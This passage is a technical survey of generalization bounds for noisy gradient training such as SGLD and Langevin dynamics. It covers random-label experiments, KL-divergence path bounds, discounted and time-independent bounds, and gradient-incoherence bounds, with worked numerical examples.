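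The theorem also implies a minimum for the expected per-example sum on random labels. A full-batch SGLD run that memorizes them has a gap of 0.9, and the bound cannot be smaller than the gap, so the expected sum must be at least 0.405n²/β. With 50,000 examples and β = 1,000,000, that is about 1,000. The minimum falls as the noise gets smaller and disappears in noiseless training. Only an experiment can show whether the per-example sum still separates true from random labels at such low noise.

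### The random-label experiments

Li and colleagues repeated a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on true and random labels. In the new version, they used noisy training and tracked the squared gradients. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks were a reduced version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and a plain network with three hidden layers.

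The values of β in the table follow from the reported noise settings. In the last three rows, β rises during training because the standard deviation of the noise was set proportional to the step size rather than to its square root.

| Data | Training examples | Batch size | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 128 | 2 million |
| MNIST | 10,000 | full batch | 17,000 to 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 and MNIST | 5,000 | 500 | 170 million to 1 billion |
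| MNIST, with clipped gradients | 250 | 10 | at least 8,000 |

The CIFAR-10 experiment with all 50,000 images comes from the first version of the paper, in May 2019. It compared true labels with entirely random ones, using momentum and an initial step size of 0.01. The squared gradients were much larger for random labels, on both training and held-out images. During training, the accumulated sum for the training images followed a curve much like that of the measured generalization gap.

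The later experiments varied the share of random labels. For the full-batch runs on MNIST, Li and colleagues repeated training five times, each time on a new random selection of 10,000 images, and estimated the average squared gradient at every step from 200 training examples. They squared each example's gradient before averaging, so this is the per-example quantity. Across the experiments, the sum was larger for data with random labels, and the curves of the bound again resembled those of the gap. They reported these results in graphs, without giving numerical values for the sums or the gaps in the text.

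The resemblance is only in shape. In the experiments with 5,000 examples, the bound was above 1, and Li and colleagues left the numbers off the vertical axis. They attribute the bound's size to constants in the theorem that are larger than necessary, but the main problem is the low noise. At the noise level they used, the bound passes 1 once the average squared gradient length, summed over the steps so far, reaches about 3. Even with the smaller constant from the full-batch theorem, the limit would be 25, which a run whose per-example gradients have an average squared length of 1 would reach in 25 steps.

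The bound may not be valid in those runs, because the step-size condition would require every example's gradient to have a norm below about 0.00014. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their steps were too large for the theorem. They explain that L is hard to estimate and that the network could not fit the data under very large noise.

They added the experiment with 250 MNIST images to check that the result still holds when all the conditions are met. They clipped every example's gradient to a length of at most 1, and random labels still gave the larger sum. But their formula for the noise in this run makes σ no larger than the step size, while the theorem as printed requires 20 times the step size at that gradient length. It is therefore unclear whether the run met the conditions.

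The bound does better for full-batch training because the noise was thousands of times stronger and the theorem has no step-size condition. With 10,000 examples and the settings above, the bound equals one thousandth of the square root of the total squared gradient, so it stays below 1 until that total reaches a million. If the theorem is true, complete memorization of random labels requires a total of at least 810,000. Li and colleagues report that the bound stayed "relatively small" in a separate run on all of MNIST, with true labels and β starting at 10,000, even as training accuracy approached 90%. That accuracy is low for MNIST, where simple networks usually exceed 98%.

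At 5,000 examples and β = 170 million, the reversed full-batch theorem would require a per-example sum of only 0.06 for memorized random labels. The theorem therefore does not imply the separation that Li and colleagues observed at such low noise. That separation is an empirical finding about neural networks, which makes it more interesting evidence that the sum predicts the gap.

This is still a fairly easy test. The experiments vary only the labels within each setting, and random labels also slow training, so the number of steps needed to reach a low loss would probably rank the runs correctly too. The graphs also omit the full-batch sum, so the experiments do not directly compare the two norms.

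### Later repetitions

*Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* repeats the test with a convolutional network trained by SGLD on 10,000 MNIST images, with the share of random labels varying from 0 to 60% across runs. All the runs reached almost zero training error, although those with more random labels took longer. Both the test error and the bound rose with the share of random labels, and the bound stayed above the test error throughout.

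This bound replaces the squared gradient of one example with the squared difference between the gradients of two examples. The reported differences are usually 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradients in Li and colleagues' bound, which accounts for most of the improvement.

Such a large reduction is puzzling. For two examples picked independently from the same set, the average squared difference between their gradients is exactly twice the variance of the gradients. If this difference were 100 times smaller than the average squared gradient, the variance would be only 0.5% of that average, and nearly all examples would have gradients pointing in almost the same direction. The per-example sum would then almost equal the full-batch sum and could hardly distinguish random labels in the way Li and colleagues found. The reduction may come from sampling, because late in training a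 few badly fitted examples can account for most of the total squared gradient, and a small sample of pairs can easily miss them.

The test also works for a different kind of training. Wei and Khardon (2025), in *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference*, studied networks in which each weight has a learned mean and standard deviation. Training adjusts these numbers by gradient descent without Langevin noise, and the randomness of the learned distribution keeps the bound finite. Their bound depends on a sum of unsquared gradient differences between two examples.

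They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 0% or 50% random labels, and with or without data augmentation (random crops and flips). The bound ranked the four combinations correctly. It was vacuous only for 50% random labels without augmentation, where the network overfitted heavily. The PAC-Bayes bounds they calculated for comparison were looser in all four cases and did not reflect the benefit of augmentation on clean labels.

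The smallest gap occurred with 50% random labels and augmentation. In that run the network did not memorize the random labels, and its training error levelled off at about 0.5, with the test error slightly higher. Wei and Khardon's bound ranked this run correctly, which a predictor that only detected random labels would not have done. This makes the experiment a better test than one in which the gap simply rises with the share of random labels.

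However, Wei and Khardon's figures are estimates rather than guarantees. The theorem requires a limit on how quickly two runs can drift apart that holds for every possible pair of starting weights, but they measured the drift in ten trials and used the mean plus four standard deviations as the limit.

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* reports upper bounds very close to the actual test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for networks trained with Langevin noise. The bounds also depend on a heuristic calibration that uses only the training data, and they come from the Gibbs distribution rather than from a sum of gradients along the training run.

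## Long training runs: why the plain sum keeps growing and how later work limits it

The earlier example's full-batch sum of 2 assumed training without noise, where the sum equals the fall in training loss. With noise the sum is larger, because the noise keeps moving the weights away from the minimum they have reached, the gradient keeps moving them back, and each move back adds to the sum. A bound based on the plain sum therefore keeps growing even after the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. Later papers stop the growth by discounting old gradients or by leaving measured gradients out of the bound.

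### How much the noise adds

Under the Langevin diffusion, the weights follow a path so rough that the ordinary chain rule fails. Over a short time dt, the noise moves each weight by a random amount whose square averages (2/β)dt. This is proportional to dt rather than dt², so the second-order term in the expansion of the loss doesn't vanish. Itô's formula is the chain rule with that term included:

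dL_S = −‖∇L_S‖² dt + (1/β) tr(H) dt + √(2/β) ∇L_S·dB

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvature in the direction of each weight. The last term averages to zero. Integrating over the run and rearranging gives

E ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇L_S‖² dt = E[L_S(w₀) − L_S(w_T)] + (1/β) E ∫₀ᵀ tr(H) dt

The left-hand side is the expected full-batch sum. On the right, the fall in loss can't exceed the initial loss, because the loss is never negative. The curvature term, however, grows without bound if the run settles in a region where the loss curves upward. For SGLD the identity is approximate, but the error goes to zero as the step size shrinks.

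The KL divergence between the paths of the real run and the gradient-free run is β/4 times this sum:

KL(path) = (β/4) × (expected fall in loss) + (1/4) E ∫₀ᵀ tr(H) dt

The noise level cancels out of the second term. More noise makes the gradients larger, but it also hides their effect better.

For a quadratic loss, L_S(w) = ½ wᵀHw, the diffusion settles into a Gaussian distribution with covariance (βH)⁻¹. The average squared gradient norm is then exactly tr(H)/β, and the path divergence grows by tr(H)/4 nats per unit of training time, even though the weight distribution no longer changes. Suppose the classifier with 50,000 examples and β = 1,000 reaches a quadratic minimum where tr(H) = 100. Its full-batch sum then grows by 0.1 per unit of time and its path divergence by 25 nats. The PAC-Bayes bound passes 1 after about 2,000 units, or 200,000 steps of size 0.01.

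Nearly all of this growth comes from comparing paths instead of final weights. For a single weight with curvature 1, if both the real run and the gradient-free run start at zero, the divergence between the paths is 24.9 nats after 100 units of time. The final weight has variance 1/β in the real run and 200/β in the gradient-free run, so the divergence between the final weights is only 2.2 nats. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2023) likewise argues that replacing the final weights with the whole path makes linear growth inevitable in the mutual-information bounds.

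The identity also qualifies the argument of Mou and colleagues that gradients shrink near a stationary point, because with noise the average squared gradient shrinks only to about tr(H)/β. The trace sums the curvature over all the weights, so this value tends to be higher in larger models, even though the number of weights does not appear in the bound.

### Discounting old gradients

Mou and colleagues limit the growth by tracking the divergence between the distribution of the current weights and a fixed prior, a method now called entropy flow. Their argument requires weight decay, so training minimizes L_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian prior ν with mean zero and variance 1/(βλ). Noise and weight decay alone would leave this Gaussian unchanged, so only the gradient of the training loss moves the distribution away from the prior.

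Let p_t be the probability density of the weights at time t. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how it changes:

∂p_t/∂t = ∇·( p_t [ ∇L_S + (1/β) ∇log(p_t/ν) ] )

Differentiating the KL divergence and integrating by parts gives

d/dt KL(p_t‖ν) = −(1/β) I_t − E[ ∇L_S · ∇log(p_t/ν) ]

where I_t = E‖∇log(p_t/ν)‖² is the relative Fisher information, another measure of how much p_t differs from ν. The first term is the pull of noise and weight decay back towards the prior, and the second is the effect of the data. For any vectors a and b, −a·b is at most (β/2)‖a‖² + ‖b‖²/(2β), so

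d/dt KL(p_t‖ν) ≤ (β/2) E‖∇L_S‖² − I_t/(2β)

A log-Sobolev inequality now turns I_t back into a KL divergence. It states that KL(p‖ν) is at most a constant times the relative Fisher information, for every distribution p. A large divergence from the prior then guarantees a strong pull back towards it. For a Gaussian ν, Mou and colleagues take the constant to be the variance, 1/(βλ), which gives

d/dt KL(p_t‖ν) ≤ (β/2) E‖∇L_S‖² − (λ/2) KL(p_t‖ν)

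Each gradient adds to the divergence, while the divergence already present leaks away at the rate λ/2. Grönwall's lemma solves inequalities of this kind. Multiplying by e^{λt/2} and integrating from a starting divergence of zero yields

KL(p_T‖ν) ≤ (β/2) ∫₀ᵀ e^{−λ(T−t)/2} E‖∇L_S(w_t)‖² dt

With λ = 0.02, a gradient from 100 units of time ago counts at 37% of its full weight, and one from 500 units ago at less than 1%.

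If the average squared gradient stays at a constant G, the right-hand side equals (βG/λ)(1 − e^{−λT/2}), which never exceeds βG/λ. The plain sum gives (β/4)GT, which grows in proportion to T. But the discounted version starts with a factor of β/2 rather than β/4, so it is larger until T reaches about 3.2/λ.

The log-Sobolev inequality for a Gaussian holds with a constant equal to half its variance. Using this sharper constant would double the discount rate to λ and halve the long-run limit to βG/(2λ).

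If the weight decay doesn't match the starting variance, the quantity inside the integral includes a multiple of the weights, whose squared length grows with the number of weights. The discrete theorem for SGLD avoids this by letting the variance of the prior change during training on a schedule that doesn't depend on the data. It therefore covers other values of λ, including zero, but with a factor of β instead of β/2.

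Without weight decay (λ = 0) and with equal steps, the weight on step k of N is roughly (k/N)^{1/4} in a long run. If the gradient norm is constant, this weighting reduces the sum by only a fifth, and the sum still grows in proportion to the training time. In this method, the sum can approach a finite limit only with weight decay.

Even with weight decay, the limit can be far above the true divergence. For a weight with curvature 1 and λ = 0.01, the bound on the divergence from the prior settles at 99 nats, while the true value is 1.8. For a model with 1,000 such weights, the total is 99,000 nats, which makes the generalization bound vacuous with 50,000 examples. The true divergence of about 1,800 nats would give a generalization bound of 0.19.

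### Time-independent bounds and their assumptions

Li and colleagues apply the entropy-flow argument to two runs on datasets that differ in one example, in order to keep the faster rate of 1/n. The reference distribution is then no longer a Gaussian prior but the distribution of weights from the second run, which depends on the loss and may have several separate peaks. They prove a log-Sobolev inequality for it at every time t, assuming that the training objective without the weight-decay term is bounded by C and has gradients no longer than L. A bounded objective can distort the Gaussian only so much, but the limit on the distortion is exponential in βC:

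expected gap ≤ (2 e^{4βC} C L / n) √( (β/λ) (1 − exp(−λT/e^{8βC})) )

With C = 1, the factor e^{4βC} is 55 at β = 1 and about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ at β = 10. For 50,000 examples, L = 10 and λ = 0.01, the long-run limit of the bound is 0.22 at β = 1 and 3 × 10¹⁵ at β = 10.

The exponential factor does not make the bound large in a short run. Since 1 − e^{−x} is at most x, the exponentials cancel and the bound never exceeds 2CL√(βT)/n, which is 0.013 at β = 10 and T = 100. The bound stays close to this expression, growing as √T, until the training time is on the order of e^{8βC}/λ. That time is 300,000 units at β = 1. At β = 10 it is more than 10³⁶ units, so no feasible run would last long enough for the bound to stop growing.

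Li and colleagues also prove a second bound, which uses the closeness of the weights to the Gibbs distribution:

expected gap ≤ 8βC²/n + 4C √(βC) exp(−λT/e^{4βC})

The first term is only 0.0016 at β = 10 with the same C and n. The second term stays near 12.6 until the training time approaches 10¹⁹. In noisy gradient descent, finite steps add a discretization error that grows with √(ηT), so a longer run needs smaller steps to keep this error from growing.

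Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-Independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-Convex Settings*, replace the bounded objective with two other assumptions. The first is smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient can change from one point to another. The second is dissipativity, which requires that far from the origin the gradient always pulls the weights back. For K steps with batches of b examples, Futami and Fujisawa give their bound as

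C₁ min( ηK, n(C₂ + 1)/(n − b) ) × ( b/(n√η) + √η )

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem but not on n, K or η. The first factor stops growing with K unless b = n. The second factor is the weak point, because √η appears in a denominator. For batches of 128 from 50,000 examples, the second factor is 0.13 at η = 0.01 but 2.6 at η = 0.000001. A smaller step brings SGLD closer to the diffusion, for which other bounds remain finite, so this blow-up comes from the method of proof. Farghly and Rebeschini avoid it in another theorem, which assumes Lipschitz losses and weight decay.

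Futami and Fujisawa also assume smoothness and dissipativity, and they remove the inverse step size. They compare runs on two independent datasets. In each step, the old divergence shrinks by a factor slightly below 1 and a new contribution proportional to η comes in. The contributions form a geometric series with a finite sum, which leads to a bound of order

√( min(1, ηK) / n )

One of the constants in this bound would remain even if both datasets always gave identical gradients. Futami and Fujisawa acknowledge this and show that the constant disappears for strongly convex losses and for bounded losses with weight decay. For both, they bound the gap by a discounted sum of the squared difference between the two datasets' full-batch gradients. For bounded losses, the discount rate is λ/(4e^{8βC}), so the exponential factor returns. With C = β = 1 and λ = 0.01, a gradient difference loses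 most of its weight only after about 1.2 million units of time.

Apart from that discounted version, these time-independent bounds use worst-case constants instead of the measured gradients in the path bounds. Two runs with the same settings and constants therefore get the same bound, even if their gradients were very different. The bounds can guarantee that the generalization gap is small, but they can't predict which run has the smaller gap.

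### When growth is part of the problem, and training beyond Langevin noise

Some of the growth with time is real if the question concerns the largest gap anywhere along a run. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* covers this case. For bounded losses, its bound on the expected largest gap up to time T is of order

√( (β/n) ∫₀ᵀ E‖∇L_S(w_t)‖² dt )

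The integral does not discount early gradients. The largest gap along the path depends on the whole path, so an early gradient remains relevant however long the run continues. A longer run also has more chances to pass through weights with a large gap. A bound on the largest gap is useful when an engineer decides when to stop by watching training progress, because a bound on the gap at a fixed time does not cover a stopping time that depends on the data.

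The derivation of the discounted sum uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which requires a precise description of the noise. In their 2025 work on Markov algorithms, Dupuis and colleagues extend entropy flow to any algorithm whose next weights depend only on the current weights, the dataset and fresh randomness, using the same rule throughout training. These include plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size.

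They let a random clock trigger the steps, at an average rate of one per unit of time, so the distribution of the weights changes smoothly in time even though each step is a jump. The bound replaces the squared gradient with a measure of how much one step of the real algorithm differs from one step of a reference algorithm that uses no data. The discount is again exponential, and its rate comes from a modified log-Sobolev inequality for the reference algorithm.

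The choice of reference algorithm is a compromise between one that returns quickly to its own equilibrium, which gives a strong discount, and one that resembles the real algorithm, which keeps each contribution small. The guarantee applies to the gap averaged over the random number of steps and does not bound the gap at any particular step. After 10,000 units of time, the number of steps has a standard deviation of 100, so the average covers a fairly narrow part of the run.

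### A bound from the noise level alone

In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, Harel and colleagues bound the gap at every time without gradients, Lipschitz constants or exponential factors. They use the same match between weight decay and initial weights as Mou and colleagues. In that setting, the diffusion has the equilibrium density

π(w) = e^{−βL_S(w)} ν(w)/Z

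where the constant Z makes the total probability 1.

The proof uses a version of the second law of thermodynamics, in which the divergence from the current distribution to the equilibrium, KL(p_t‖π), never increases. This follows from the data-processing inequality because each random update leaves π unchanged. It holds even if the process never gets close to equilibrium, which is why no mixing time appears.

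The rest is bookkeeping. Substituting the formula for π gives

KL(p_t‖ν) = KL(p_t‖π) − β E[L_S(w_t)] − log Z

At the start, p₀ = ν, so

KL(p₀‖π) = β E[L_S(w₀)] + log Z

The second law allows KL(p₀‖π) to replace KL(p_t‖π) in the first line. The log Z terms cancel, leaving

KL(p_t‖ν) ≤ β ( E[L_S(w₀)] − E[L_S(w_t)] )

The divergence from the prior is at most β times the expected fall in training loss. Since the loss is never negative, Harel and colleagues drop the second expectation. For an error measure between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset,

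E[gap at time t] ≤ √( (β E[L_S(w₀)] + log(1/δ)) / n )

Their corollary for Langevin dynamics has 2n in the denominator, but the abstract and the general theorem behind the corollary have n, which the figures here use. With standard initial weights, the initial loss doesn't grow with the size of the network, and it is about 2.3 for a ten-class classifier. At β = 1,000 with 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.21 throughout training, and anyone can calculate it before training starts.

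If a network memorizes random labels, the right-hand side must be at least 0.9, the size of the gap. With 50,000 examples, that requires β to be at least about 17,600. A smaller β means more noise, and this kind of training then cannot memorize random labels on average, no matter how large the network is or how long it trains. Harel and colleagues describe this as a possible advantage of noise, because when a model cannot learn, noise keeps the training error high too, so the training error isn't misleading.

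The bound itself cannot rank runs on true and random labels, because the initial loss is the same for both.

Harel and colleagues tested noise levels with β on the order of n on small binary versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and on an artificial parity problem. For overparameterized networks, they could choose β so that the training error plus the bound stayed below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. They say these bounds are still not very tight. A small amount of noise could reduce the gap without raising the test error much.

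The required weight decay is weak when β is large. If the initial weights have a variance of 1/1,000, as is typical for a layer 1,000 units wide, λ is 1,000/β, or 0.02 at β = 50,000. Harel and colleagues found that such weak decay had no significant effect over practical training times. Their analysis also covers training without weight decay if the weights start uniformly distributed in a box and bounce off its walls.

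A guarantee that holds at all times seems to require some form of confinement. Without it, a sufficiently flexible model would probably fit random labels eventually, and no valid bound could then stay small. The other main restriction is continuous time. The second law also holds for discrete steps, but the equilibrium of SGLD with finite steps is not exactly π, and usually no one can write it down. Dupuis and colleagues object similarly to using the method for general Markov algorithms, which may not have an equilibrium.

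### Which bound is smaller

The plain sum bounds the KL divergence by β/4 times the full-batch sum, and the second-law argument bounds it by β times the fall in loss. The plain sum therefore gives the tighter bound as long as it is less than four times the fall in loss. By the Itô identity, this holds early in training, before the curvature term builds up.

In a long training run, the discounted sum approaches β/λ times the recent average squared gradient. The sum is smaller than the second-law bound if that average is less than λ times the fall in loss. Strong weight decay and flat valleys make this more likely.

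The table below gives the three limits on the KL divergence, in nats, for an invented run with β = 1,000. The training loss falls by 2 almost immediately, which adds 2 to the full-batch sum. After that, the average squared gradient stays at 0.1.

| Training time | Plain sum | Discounted sum, λ = 0.02 | Discounted sum, λ = 0.2 | Noise level and fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 525 | 1,040 | 952 | 2,000 |
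| 10 | 750 | 1,381 | 684 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3,528 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 25,500 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,000 |

With 50,000 examples, the bound on the generalization gap is 0.10 at 500 nats, 0.20 at 2,000, 0.32 at 5,000 and 0.71 at 25,500.

The per-example bound of Li and colleagues also keeps growing in a long run, but its rate of 1/n keeps it small for longer. For full-batch training, it remains below the second-law bound until the per-example sum reaches n/2 times the fall in loss, or 50,000 in this example. If the squared gradients of individual examples average 10, the run reaches that sum after 5,000 units of time. The two bounds are not quite comparable, since the per-example bound covers only the average gap over datasets.

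When β is around 1, the time-independent bounds with exponential factors can be small, but the second-law bound of √(β/n) is also small and needs fewer assumptions.

### Very low noise

The second-law bound is usually vacuous once β exceeds n, because the initial loss is typically of order 1. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2026) extends the bound to this range by using the training loss at higher noise levels.

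Write ⟨L_S⟩_β′ for the average training loss under the equilibrium distribution at inverse temperature β′. The constant Z depends on β, and differentiating −log Z with respect to β gives exactly this average loss. At β = 0, the equilibrium is the prior and log Z is zero. Integrating from there gives

−log Z = ∫₀^β ⟨L_S⟩_β′ dβ′

and therefore

KL(π‖ν) = ∫₀^β ( ⟨L_S⟩_β′ − ⟨L_S⟩_β ) dβ′

On a graph of average training loss against β′, the divergence is the area between the curve and its final height. The second-law bound is the area of the rectangle between that height and the initial loss. Because the curve never rises, the divergence never exceeds the bound, and the divergence is much smaller if the loss falls while the noise is still strong.

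For example, suppose that n = 50,000, β = 100,000, and the average loss in a two-class problem starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.01. The loss drops at β′ = 1,000 with true labels, but only at β′ = 50,000 with random labels. The areas are 490 and 24,500 nats, which give bounds of about 0.10 and 0.70. The second-law bound is 0.99 in both cases. Training loss is almost zero for both kinds of labels at low noise, but it differs between them in runs at higher noise.

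These figures are for the equilibrium. During training, the bound is a weighted average of the full rectangle and the area under the curve:

KL(p_t‖ν) ≤ r_t β E[L_S(w₀)] + (1 − r_t) ∫₀^β ⟨L_S⟩_β′ dβ′

The weight r_t is the current distribution's divergence from the equilibrium, as a fraction of its initial value. It starts at 1 and never increases. If the equilibrium satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, r_t falls exponentially, but possibly at the very slow rates that make the bounds of Li and colleagues impractical. At worst, the result matches the bound of Harel and colleagues.

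Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil tested the idea with SGLD on 8,000 images, using nine values of β from 0 to 64,000. In a two-class version of MNIST with true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and to 0.1 at β = 1,000. With random labels, it reached about 0.1 only at β = 64,000. At that point the bound for the random labels was above 0.5, as it has to be, while the bound for the true labels stayed close to the test error.

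This close agreement depends on the calibration, since a rigorous calculation would need step sizes of around 10⁻⁷, far too small for practical training. The calibration multiplies the area for random labels by the smallest factor that brings its bound up to the known error of 0.5, then applies the same factor to the area for true labels. The factors were 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Because both are below 1, the calibration lowers the estimates, so the results are predictions rather than guarantees.

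On the full ten-class version of MNIST, the bounds were much looser. A convolutional network had a test error of 1.8% and a bound of 20.3%, and a fully connected network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%. The best earlier bounds the paper lists for the same architectures, from networks trained specifically to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound, were 21.7% and 31.6%.

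## Removing the part of the gradient that all datasets share

The full-batch sum includes the full squared norm of every gradient, even when a step along that gradient lowers the loss on new examples as much as the training loss. Such a step leaves the generalization gap unchanged, and almost any dataset from the same distribution would have led to it. From 2019 onwards, several papers subtracted this shared part and counted only what remained.

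### How fast the gap grows

As shown earlier, the training loss falls at the rate ‖∇L_S‖² under gradient flow. By the same argument, the population risk changes at the rate

dL_μ/dt = −⟨∇L_μ, ∇L_S⟩

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two vectors. The gap is L_μ − L_S, so it grows at the rate

d(gap)/dt = ‖∇L_S‖² − ⟨∇L_μ, ∇L_S⟩

This formula is exact. If the training gradient and the population gradient are equal, the two terms cancel and the gap does not change. If they are orthogonal, the second term is zero and the gap grows as fast as the full-batch sum. If they point in opposing directions, the gap grows faster than that sum. Suppose, for example, that the training gradient is (2, 1) and the population gradient is (2, 0). The squared length of the training gradient is 5 and the inner product is 4, so the gap grows at a rate of 1.

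Langevin noise adds (1/β)(tr H_μ − tr H_S) to the average rate, where H_μ and H_S are the Hessians of the two losses. This term is zero if the two Hessians have the same trace.

The formula can't usefully predict the gap, because ∇L_μ is unknown and estimating it requires held-out data, which could be used to measure the gap directly. But the formula's average over datasets is easy to calculate for the first step, when the weights do not yet depend on the training set. *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (2021) calculates this average for a small step of size η. Let v be the variance of the gradient across examples. On average, the test loss falls by η‖∇L_μ‖² and the training loss falls by η‖∇L_μ‖² + ηv/n. The contribution of the shared gradient cancels, so the gap grows by ηv/n.

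*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) builds an optimizer around the ratio of these two falls, a ratio taken from earlier work by Liu and colleagues. In the notation here, it is ‖∇L_μ‖²/(‖∇L_μ‖² + v/n). The ratio is close to 1 if the examples have similar gradients, and zero if the population gradient is zero.

### Estimating a mean

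One learning problem is simple enough to work out in full. Each example z is a vector of d numbers from a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ² in every direction. The loss is ℓ(w, z) = ½‖w − z‖², so training estimates the mean. Write z̄ for the average of the n training examples. The full-batch gradient is w − z̄, and gradient flow from w = 0 gives

w_t = (1 − e^{−t}) z̄

The gradient at time t is −e^{−t} z̄, with squared length e^{−2t}‖z̄‖². Integrating over a long run gives ½‖z̄‖². Since ‖z̄‖² averages ‖m‖² + dσ²/n over datasets,

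expected full-batch sum → ½(‖m‖² + dσ²/n)

For the gap, the growth formula simplifies to e^{−t}⟨z̄, z̄ − m⟩. The inner product averages dσ²/n, and the gap starts at zero on average, so

expected gap at time T = (1 − e^{−T}) dσ²/n → dσ²/n

The mean m appears in the sum but not in the gap. The table compares two cases with d = 100, σ = 1 and n = 1,000.

| | m = 0 | ‖m‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in training loss, equal to the full-batch sum | 0.05 | 50.05 |
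| Fall in population risk | −0.05 | 49.95 |
| Generalization gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The full-batch sum is 1,001 times as large in the second case as in the first, although the gap is the same. Almost all of the extra movement is towards m, and every dataset of this kind would produce that movement. In the first case there is nothing to learn, so the training gradient leads away from the true mean, the population risk rises, and the gap is twice the sum.

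The per-example sum has a different problem, which is that it keeps growing after the generalization gap levels off. The gradient on example i is w − zᵢ, which differs from the full-batch gradient by z̄ − zᵢ for any weights w. The variance between examples therefore averages dσ²(n − 1)/n, or 99.9, throughout the run, and the variance sum grows by 99.9 per unit of time. After 10 units, the expected per-example sum is about 999 for m = 0 and 1,049 for ‖m‖ = 10. After 100 units, it is 9,990 and 10,040. The generalization gap reaches 0.063 after one unit and stays at 0.10 from about the tenth.

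Subtracting the full-batch sum thus removes the dependence on m but not the growth with time. In this example an exponential discount removes the growth too:

expected gap at time T = (1/(n − 1)) ∫₀ᵀ e^{−(T−t)} × (expected variance at time t) dt

The discount arises because gradient flow pulls runs on different datasets together. If two runs started from different weights but trained on the same dataset, the distance between them would shrink as e^{−t}. Training on different datasets keeps pushing the runs apart, and the distance settles where the two effects balance.

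In *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Yang (2025) derives a differential equation of this kind for general networks. A contraction factor brings together runs on slightly different datasets, and a perturbation factor accounts for the difference in data. The solution depends on the whole training trajectory and on the untrained network's errors. Yang reports that the solution matches known results for high-dimensional linear regression exactly and closely follows the measured gap for several network architectures, datasets and sample sizes.

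### Forecasting the gradient from the other examples

A reference run that follows a good forecast of the gradient stays closer to the real run than one that uses no gradient. But making a forecast requires data, and the prior must not depend on the examples the guarantee covers.

Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, solve this by splitting the training set at random. The prior may depend on m of the examples, and the guarantee covers the loss on the other n − m. Since the split is random and the training algorithm ignores it, the average loss on the second group equals the average training loss. A bound for the second group is therefore a bound for the whole training set. (This m is a number of examples and has nothing to do with the mean above.)

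The best choice is usually m = n − 1, which leaves out a single example z. Let g_z be the gradient on z and a the average gradient of the others. The real run follows the full-batch gradient, which is ((n − 1)a + g_z)/n, while the reference run follows a. The difference is

ξ = (g_z − a)/n

Negrea and colleagues call the disagreement measured by ξ the *incoherence* of the gradients. Li and colleagues had replaced z with a blank example that has no gradient, so the difference in their proof was g_z/n. The new construction instead replaces g_z with the average of the other gradients.

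The three gradients in the first section were (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). Leaving out (3, 3) gives a forecast of (1.5, 1.5), while the true average is (2, 2), so ξ is (0.5, 0.5) and its squared length is 0.5. Leaving out either of the others gives a squared length of 1.25. The three squared lengths average 1, which equals the variance between the gradients (4) divided by (n − 1)² (also 4). This relation always holds, so averaging over the choice of z turns the sum of squared incoherences into the variance sum.

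The rest of the proof uses familiar steps. Each SGLD step contributes (β/4)η‖ξ‖² to the KL divergence, and the total limits the mutual information between the final weights and z, given the other examples. For full-batch SGLD and a loss between 0 and C, the result is

expected gap ≤ (C/(n − 1)) √((β/8) × expected variance sum)

The theorem needs no Lipschitz constant and no limit on the step size. Negrea and colleagues print a smaller constant because the main text of their paper gives half the correct KL divergence for one step. The formula here uses the correct value, which appears in a worked example in their appendix.

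Suppose again that a classifier has 50,000 training examples, β = 1,000, a full-batch sum of 2 and a per-example sum of 200. The variance sum is then 198, and the bound on the expected gap in error rate is 0.0031. The bound of Li and colleagues was 0.013, about four times as large. Almost all of the improvement comes from a sharper conversion of the KL divergence into a gap, since removing the shared gradient only lowers the sum from 200 to 198.

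The bound grows slowly as m, the number of examples used for the forecast, shrinks. For full-batch training, it is proportional to 1/√((n − 1)m), so using half the examples makes it only √2 times as large as using nearly all of them. Using 100 of the 50,000 examples would make it about 22 times as large.

With minibatches, the comparison with a data-free prior shows exactly what the forecast removes. For batches of b examples, and ignoring a factor very close to 1, the two bounds on the expected gap are

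data-free prior: C √((β/(8n)) × (full-batch sum + variance sum/b))

subset prior: C √((β/(8n)) × variance sum/b)

The table gives their values for the same classifier. For simplicity, the sums stay the same at every batch size.

| Batch size | Data-free prior | Prior from the other examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 128 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| 50,000 (full batch) | 0.071 | 0.003 |

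Subtracting a forecast of the average gradient makes the bound much smaller when batches are large, because the gradient that all datasets share then makes up most of each batch's gradient. It helps little with very small batches, where most of the gradient comes from the random choice of examples.

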